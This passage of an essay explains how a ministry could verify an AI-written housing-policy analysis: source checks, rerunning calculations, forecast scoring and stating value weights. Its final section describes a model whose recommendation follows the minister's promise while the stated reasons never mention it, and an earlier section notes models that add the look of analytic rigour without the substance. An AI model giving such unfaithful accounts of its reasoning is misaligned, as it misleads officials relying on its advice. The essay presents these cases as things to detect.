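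| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not state the likelihood of an event in the same sentence as their confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgment. A forecast for the ministry might read, "It is likely that at least 40,000 more households will claim. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have data from only one earlier reform."

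By these standards the model's housing advice is poor. It cites no study for the eviction figure, states without qualification that 40,000 more households "will" claim, and omits what landlords might do. An evaluator can find these faults by reading the text. The probability terms also let an evaluator check forecasts in bulk. The outcome of one reform can't show that "likely" was the wrong word, but if a model uses it for 100 forecasts, roughly 55 to 80 should come true.

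ODNI says that judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy". This rule concerns what caused a judgment, so it can't be checked by reading the stated reasons. Human analysts under political pressure can go to an independent ombuds. For a model, someone would have to test whether a policy preference influenced the judgment, in the same way as for the minister's promise.

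Models also make it easy to appear to follow the standards without doing the analysis they require. If a prompt mentions Directive 203, the model will readily add probability terms, descriptions of sources and a section on alternatives. That section may only reflect the prompt, whereas one written by a person is some evidence that they thought about the alternatives, though people also write such sections as a formality. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that these models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative.

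ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate directive, addresses this mainly by keeping staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. They must be able to challenge, reject or replace a system's recommendations. Agencies must audit their systems and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. They must normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data. Where relevant, the systems must also let analysts meet the standards in Directive 203. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. This seems a large gap, since a free chatbot can also write a convincing assessment.

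### Checking the work and keeping the record

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's handbook for British government analysts, uses "verification" narrowly, to mean checking that an analysis meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that it is fit for its purpose.

In the housing case, verification would confirm that the forecast followed the agreed method and that the sums are right. Validation would test whether the method suits the decision. A method that leaves out the possibility that landlords will raise rents does not, so the advice could fail validation even if its arithmetic is correct.

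The handbook usually treats AI as a "black box model", one whose workings people can't see or easily understand. It allows such models without requiring anyone to explain them, and puts more weight on how analysts design the work and on experts who validate the outputs. It recommends measures such as comparing AI results with known answers and considering automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. This approach is sensible for a model that forecasts claims every year, because each forecast can be checked against that year's claims. It is less helpful for a single recommendation to raise the ceiling, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

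The Government Analysis Function's handbook lets one person fill several roles in simple projects, but the analyst and the assurer, who formally checks the work, must always be separate. It doesn't specify whether a second model could be the assurer. Since models share many mistakes, a second one would provide less independence than the rule appears meant to ensure. The handbook makes an individual accountable for each role, so a person would still have to answer for the check.

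Analysts should also keep logs of their assumptions and decisions. The log should give each assumption's effect and reliability, the reason for it, the date, who made it and who approved it. An entry for the housing advice might record that an economist assumed landlords would keep rents steady, and that most of the benefit to tenants would disappear if they didn't. A member of parliament could question the economist about that entry a year later.

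Such a log is a reliable record of what the analysts did only if its entries date from when they did it. A model could write a complete set of entries after the decision, each with a believable reason and author. To prevent this, the ministry would have to save each entry when someone makes the choice, using version control, which keeps a history of every change. For AI-assisted work, it would make sense to also save the prompts, the model's version and the outputs that the analysts rejected. If the minister's promise was in the prompt, a reader of the log could then find it and test its influence, even if the model's explanation left it out.

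Newer British guidance also leaves responsibility with people. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* tells analysts to validate what AI tools produce and says they remain accountable for how they interpret it. According to *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*, official statisticians set up a steering group in early 2026 to find and fill gaps in their guidance. *Using AI*, from the Government Digital Service (GDS), asks staff to disclose their use of AI so that others can see how they did the work and possibly repeat it. It also suggests that they avoid using a language model for unfamiliar tasks, because they may not be able to check the result. That advice would be hard to follow for a ministry without a housing economist, which has the most to gain from the model's analysis of the rental market.

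## What would it take to verify an AI-written policy analysis?

A policy analysis contains several kinds of claim, and a non-expert can check some of them in minutes. A ministry without a housing economist therefore doesn't have to accept or reject an analysis of the rental market as a whole, even though it can't judge all of it.

| Part | In the housing advice | Check | Where judgment takes over |
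|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced fact | Rents have risen by 20 percent | Open the source and compare it with the sentence | Whether this rent index suits the purpose |
| Calculation | 40,000 households at 1,500 euros each cost 60 million | Run it again from the same inputs | Whether it includes every cost that matters |
| Causal estimate | Wider eligibility cut evictions by a tenth | Redo the study's analysis, then see whether the advice survives other values | Whether the effect would be the same this time |
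| Forecast | 40,000 more households will claim | Record it now and compare it with the outcome | How far to rely on it until then |
| Value weight | Tenants have a better claim than first-time buyers | Find the weight at which the advice would change | What the weight should be |
| How the model reached its advice | "I recommended this because..." | Change the input and run the model again | Which influences to test |

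The causal claim in the last row is about the model, unlike a causal estimate, which is about the world, such as how an allowance affects evictions. The first five rows contain premise claims. To test the inference claim, that these premises together support the higher ceiling, the ministry has to work out which combinations of values would reverse the recommendation.

### Sources that don't exist

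Governments have published documents that fail the easiest of these checks. In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy 16 days after it was published for comment. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes his statement that the reference list contained fictitious sources, most plausibly because someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. Malatsi didn't say how many, but iAfrica reports that the civil rights group Article One found at least six of the 67 sources were fabricated.

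ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had similar trouble with two reports from autumn 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were wrong. For example, a link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who found the errors, said a single click would have been enough to catch them.

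One click is enough only if it lands on a bad footnote. Suppose a South African official had picked ten of the 67 sources at random and opened them, and exactly six of the 67 were fake. The chance that all ten were genuine is

(61/67) × (60/66) × ... × (52/58) ≈ 0.36.

So this check would have missed all six about 36 percent of the time. The official would have had to open 26 sources for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The same ten-source check would have missed all 26 of ENISA's bad footnotes about 58 percent of the time.

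Opening a source takes little effort, so there is less reason to check only a sample of citations. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, proposes that governments require citation audits before publication, much as they require financial audits. Software could do a good part of this, but a person would still need to check the doubtful cases, because a genuine page may have moved or a working link may lead to the wrong document.

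A sentence can be true even if its footnote is bad. The hacker group exists, and Microsoft does write about it. But a reader who can't find the cited source can't use it to check the sentence, and learns that nobody else checked the sentence either.

### Sources that don't support the sentence

A real source may not support the claim that cites it. The rent figure of 20 percent could link to a real table from the national statistics office that covers only new leases. Someone who clicked the link and saw "20" on an official page would probably stop checking.

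Some claims are harder to check and require more reading. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella et al., 2025) states that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80 percent of observed social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) worldwide. A working link would show that someone had published such a figure. To check the claim, a reader would also have to find out what the publisher counted as AI-supported, and whether "observed" meant a sample of the world's messages or those sent to one security company's customers.

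George recommends that research tools cite only sources they have retrieved, and tell the user when they can't find one. This should prevent most invented sources but does less to prevent misread ones, so the ministry should also ask the model to quote the passage behind each factual sentence. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the source, and an official can compare it with the model's sentence without reading 40 pages. For the most important claims, the official should still read the surrounding paragraph, since a quotation can leave out the qualification that follows it.

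As with the review of 30 studies, quotations can't reveal which studies the model left out.

### Letting a program do the calculation

Models have become much better at applying tax rules, but they still make mistakes. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models calculated fewer than a third of simplified American tax returns correctly. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a different test with 55 invented taxpayers, includes models from autumn 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on the final outcome of the return, at 81.8 percent. No model got every key field right in more than 64.0 percent of cases.

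A ministry can avoid many of these errors by giving the calculation to a conventional program such as PolicyEngine, which is open source and encodes the rules of hundreds of taxes and benefits. PolicyEngine computes what a household owes and receives. It can also do this for a whole population under a proposed reform, which economists call microsimulation.

In March 2023, PolicyEngine added a button labelled "Explain with AI". *AI Enters the Picture*, a book chapter about the project, describes what happens when someone clicks it:

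1. PolicyEngine has already computed the result from its coded rules, along with every intermediate step.
2. It sends those steps and the relevant thresholds to Claude.
3. Claude describes them in ordinary language, for example that a family qualifies for a nutrition programme because it has a child under five and its income is below the limit.

The model never determines the number. In another of the chapter's examples, a household would lose 67 percent of any extra income. The explanation divides this into 22 points of federal income tax, 6 of state income tax, 7.65 of payroll tax, and 21 and 10 points from two shrinking tax credits, which add up to 66.65. A reader can check each component against PolicyEngine's record. This would reveal, for instance, if the model had swapped the two credits, an error that wouldn't change the total.

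With this design, a reader can check both the result of the calculation and, as with the Prolog tax programs, the account of what produced it.

Even when a model uses a calculator, the wording of its analysis still needs checking. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) reports a test on 100 invented households and 14 kinds of tax and benefit output. Without tools, models came within 10 percent of the reference value in about 62 to 72 percent of cases. With access to the PolicyEngine calculator, three models scored 100 percent. But the test took the figure directly from PolicyEngine's output, not from the model's reply, and supplied the household if the model had left it out. The reference values also came from PolicyEngine, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. The result shows that using the calculator works, but the test didn't check whether the models described its results correctly.

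The coded rules can also be wrong. PolicyEngine's current documentation for the test, *PolicyBench*, describes its reference values as "not administrative truth". DAPLab's system reduces this risk. Each of its 3,142 tax rules sets one field on a form and names its official source, and an accountant checked every rule against that source.

AI-written analyses can also go wrong where programmes interact. When PolicyEngine's staff had AI agents write analyses, the agents could implement two British benefits correctly one at a time but miss how a cut in one affected the other. An analysis of a housing allowance could easily contain this mistake, since tenants who receive the allowance often receive other benefits as well.

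PolicyEngine also leaves the harder parts of an analysis to people. Estimates of how households would respond to a reform come from economic research, and people have to judge whether a fall in poverty is worth its cost. The program can calculate how much Ana would receive under a higher ceiling, but it can't determine whether her landlord would raise the rent.

### Testing a stated reason against the law

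A different tool checks the reasons for a decision about one person. CalFresh is California's version of SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States. When a county refuses or stops someone's benefits, it must send a notice with the legal basis for doing so. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that tests whether the reason in such a notice supports the decision:

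1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the regulations into formal rules, each with a citation.
2. The same model translates the reason in the notice into the same formal vocabulary.
3. The system adds facts from the record of the person's appeal, such as income and household size.
4. A solver tests whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the decision can all hold together. If they can't, it returns a small set of rules that conflict with the rest.

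In one case, San Diego County had stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, totaling $2,678.41. The limit in the case file was $2,082, so the solver accepted the reason. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the solver rejected the combination and flagged the income rule.

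The hearing record lists two income limits for a household of one, 1,354 dollars under the ordinary standard and 2,082 dollars under a more generous one. The man's income exceeded both. But for a person with an income of 1,700 dollars, the verdict would depend on which limit someone had put in the file, and the solver would not detect an incorrect choice.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 real cases, each with its original decision and with the opposite one. The solver gave the expected verdict in about 98 percent of the tests but was worse at naming the relevant rules. Its scores for that task ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and irrelevant rules.

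This was a fairly easy test, because a careful clerk would notice that a reason such as "your income is too high" can't support an approval. A notice that cites the right rule but overlooks an exception would be harder to catch. Because one model translates both the regulations and the notice, it could also mistranslate a term the same way in both, making them appear to agree when they don't. As with any formalization, someone who knows the law has to read the rules.

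Such a system could check the letter telling Bruno he gets no housing allowance because his lease isn't registered. It would test the inference claim, but its test of the premise claims would be only as reliable as the facts in the file. As with Ana's derivation, the letter could fail the check even if the decision was right, or pass even if the stated reason didn't produce the decision.

### Linking conclusions to data

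Most of a policy analysis consists of neither legal rules nor single cases but of statements about data. For those, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a model to build a map of its evidence as it works. The map has three kinds of link:

- *Computation.* When the model runs code, the software records which data and earlier results went into each new result.
- *Binding.* The model writes a sentence about a result and leaves a gap for the number, which the software fills in. It rejects a sentence that isn't attached to any result.
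- *Inference.* The model derives a conclusion from earlier sentences and states why it follows.

Suppose the model has to decide which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A holds 120 units, uses 30 a day and waits six days for new stock. The code divides 120 by 30, and the model attaches the sentence "A will run out in four days" to the result. From this and two similar sentences, it infers that A should be restocked first. A manager who disagrees can find out whether the problem is in the stock figures, the division, one of the sentences or the final inference.

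An official checking the housing advice could trace the 60 million euros back to 40,000 × 1,500, and then see where the 40,000 came from. It might be the output of a forecast based on the ministry's records, or a number the model wrote into its code. Both would count as linked, but they deserve very different amounts of trust.

A link shows where a number came from, but not whether the sentence describes it correctly. Jin and colleagues warn of this, and one of their own examples illustrates it. In a report on 138,236 card payments, the model wrote that fee rates range from 10 to 99 percent, with an average of 54.3 percent. These numbers trace back correctly to the file of fees, but payment companies don't take half of every purchase, so the model presumably got the units wrong.

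Jin and colleagues measured how well answers were supported by having a language model split each answer into single claims and judge whether the evidence backed them. The evidence supported 87.6 percent of VeriGraph's claims and 78.5 percent of those from the next best system, GPT-5.4 with a tool for running code. The comparison is slightly uneven because the judging model used the whole record of GPT-5.4's work, but for VeriGraph it used the linked sentences, which VeriGraph's own model had written. If one of those sentences misdescribed its number, the answer could repeat the mistake and still count as supported.

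An answer can also be well supported without being useful. A version of VeriGraph trained without one stage had 95.0 percent of its claims supported, but scored about half as high overall on the tasks as the full version.

VeriGraph makes calculations easy to check and lays out the inferences for a person to assess. It covers the causal claim only in part, because the figures came from the recorded code, but the record doesn't explain why the model chose that analysis over another that would have favoured the opposite advice.

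### Checking the housing advice

Suppose the ministry asks the model to expand its advice into a full analysis and receives 12 pages with 30 sources. The analysis still includes the four original reasons. All new figures in this example, including the staff time, are invented.

An official opens all 30 sources. One doesn't exist, so the ministry deletes the sentence that relied on it. The rent figure matches the official index for all tenancies. The eviction study is real and found a fall of a tenth, but its margin of error runs from no effect to a fall of a fifth. The analysis gave only the middle value.

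The official also asks a university economist which studies the analysis left out. She names several in which landlords took between 20 and 80 percent of an increase in housing allowances by raising rents.

One check is to rerun the calculation. The multiplication behind the 60 million euros is right, but when the ministry runs the new ceiling through a coded version of its rules, the total is 75 million. The allowance shrinks as a tenant's income approaches the ceiling, so a higher ceiling also increases payments to existing recipients. These 50,000 people would get an average of 300 euros more, which adds 15 million. The reserve of 80 million still covers the reform, but with 5 million left over instead of 20 million.

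Someone who checked only the multiplication would have accepted the original figure. If the ministry has no coded version of its rules, a model could draft one, but people would have to review it. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports that models convert benefit rules into code more successfully when the rules are simple and the instructions are detailed.

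First, to check the causal estimate, the ministry can have someone redo the eviction study from its data. Models can help if they can run code. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, gave models 35 statistical tasks based on an American population survey. With access to the data and code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right, though other models varied widely. Without that access, errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusions.

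Reproducing an estimate confirms the computation, but not the assumption behind it. The eviction study compares households that became eligible with similar ones that didn't, and assumes that the two groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes. An economist can look for evidence against this assumption, such as different trends before the reform, but no calculation can prove it.

The ministry can still find out how much the estimate matters. If 2 percent of the 40,000 new households would normally face eviction each year, that is 800 evictions. The middle estimate is that the reform would prevent 80 of them, with a margin of error from 0 to 160. Even if it prevented 160, the reform would cost about 470,000 euros per eviction prevented. The second reason therefore adds little to the case, whichever value is right, and the ministry needn't spend weeks refining the estimate.

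The landlords' share matters far more. Tenants keep 60 million of the 75 million if landlords take 20 percent, but only 15 million if landlords take 80 percent.

Verifying the analysis requires a recorded forecast about something that would affect the ministry's decision. The forecast "40,000 more households will claim" will almost certainly be wrong, because the real number is unlikely to be exactly 40,000. After the 15 million for existing recipients, the reserve has 65 million left, enough for 43,333 new households. The forecast to record is therefore the probability that more than 43,333 new households will claim in the first year.

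The model puts the probability at 30 percent and the economist at 50 percent. The ministry records both, with the date and the register that will settle the question. A year later it can score each forecast with

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If claims stay below the limit, the model scores 0.09 and the economist 0.25. If they exceed it, the model scores 0.49 and the economist still scores 0.25.

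It takes more than one score to show who is the better forecaster, but a few dozen are enough. The ministry could start collecting scores sooner by having the model forecast next month's events. If the ministry leaves the ceiling where it is, it will never be able to score the forecast of what would follow a rise.

**State the value weights.** "Tenants have a better claim than first-time buyers" is too vague to test. Suppose the alternative is to spend the same 75 million on grants for buyers, who would keep 45 million after sellers had raised their prices. Let w be the value the government places on an extra euro for a tenant, compared with an extra euro for a buyer. The two options are equally good when

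w × (what tenants keep) = 45 million.

| Landlords' share | Tenants keep | Weight at which the options are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 million | 0.75 |
| 40% | 45 million | 1.0 |
| 60% | 30 million | 1.5 |
| 80% | 15 million | 3.0 |

The original reason implies only that w is above 1, which is enough to favor the higher ceiling if landlords take 40 percent or less. If the minister decides that a euro for a tenant is worth 1.5 times as much, the higher ceiling is better as long as landlords take less than 60 percent. The economist's range extends to 80 percent, so even someone who accepts the minister's weight can't tell from the evidence whether the higher ceiling is better.

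Anyone can check that the analysis used a weight of 1.5, though nobody can verify that 1.5 is the right weight. A member of parliament who prefers 1.0 can see what the analysis would conclude with that weight. They can't do this if the model gives only a phrase such as "a better claim" instead of a number.

### Reversing the minister's promise

The last step tests the claim about how the model reached its advice. The ministry prepares two more versions of its question, one in which the minister has promised to lower the ceiling and one with no promise. Everything else stays the same, including the model's version and settings. If the model searches the web, the ministry should give it a fixed set of documents instead, so that different search results can't cause differences between its answers.

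It runs each version 30 times in fresh conversations:

| Minister's promise | Runs that recommend a higher ceiling |
|---|---|
| To raise the ceiling | 28 of 30 |
| None | 19 of 30 |
| To lower the ceiling | 4 of 30 |

Chance can't plausibly account for a gap between 28 and 4. An official then reads the analyses and finds that none of them gives the minister's preference as a reason. The rents, evictions, budget and tenants' needs were identical in the first and last versions, so they can't explain why the advice was different. They may have had some influence, since the model recommended a higher ceiling in 19 of the 30 runs without a promise. But the causal claim fails because the text wrongly presents them as the whole explanation.

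If the analyses had stated that they followed the minister's preference, the advice would be just as biased, but the causal claim could be correct. The official would at least know to ask for an analysis without the preference.

The details of the texts are also worth comparing. Suppose the runs in favour of a higher ceiling mostly assume that landlords take 20 percent, those against it mostly assume 70 percent, and each cites a genuine study accurately. All the texts would then pass every check on their sources and calculations, and the ministry would discover the selective use of studies only by comparing them.

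If the advice hadn't changed, the result would have ruled out only a large effect of this promise as worded. As with planted hints, it wouldn't have covered influences that nobody varied.

### What the checks cost

| Step | Staff time | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Open 30 sources and ask about missing ones | 1 day | Studies that neither the model nor the economist knew of |
| Rerun the calculation | 2 days, if the rules are already in code | Costs outside the rules, such as extra staff |
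| Vary the causal estimate | 5 days | What landlords would do this time |
| Record the forecasts | 2 hours now, 2 hours in a year | The number of claims, until the year is over |
| State the value weights | Half a day, plus the minister's decision | Whether the weights are right |
| Reverse the promise | 1 day, mostly reading | Influences that nobody tested |

The checks take about ten working days in total, half of them for the causal estimate. That is little time for a decision worth 75 million euros a year, but it uses up much of the time the ministry saved by having a model write the analysis. For a minor decision, the ministry might check only the sources and the calculation. It could also start by reversing the promise, since that step needs no housing economist and a bad result would justify checking everything else more closely.

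These checks apply only to claims in the analysis. The model compared a higher ceiling with grants for buyers because the ministry asked about those two options. If building more flats would help tenants more than either, all six parts could pass and the ministry would still choose the wrong policy.
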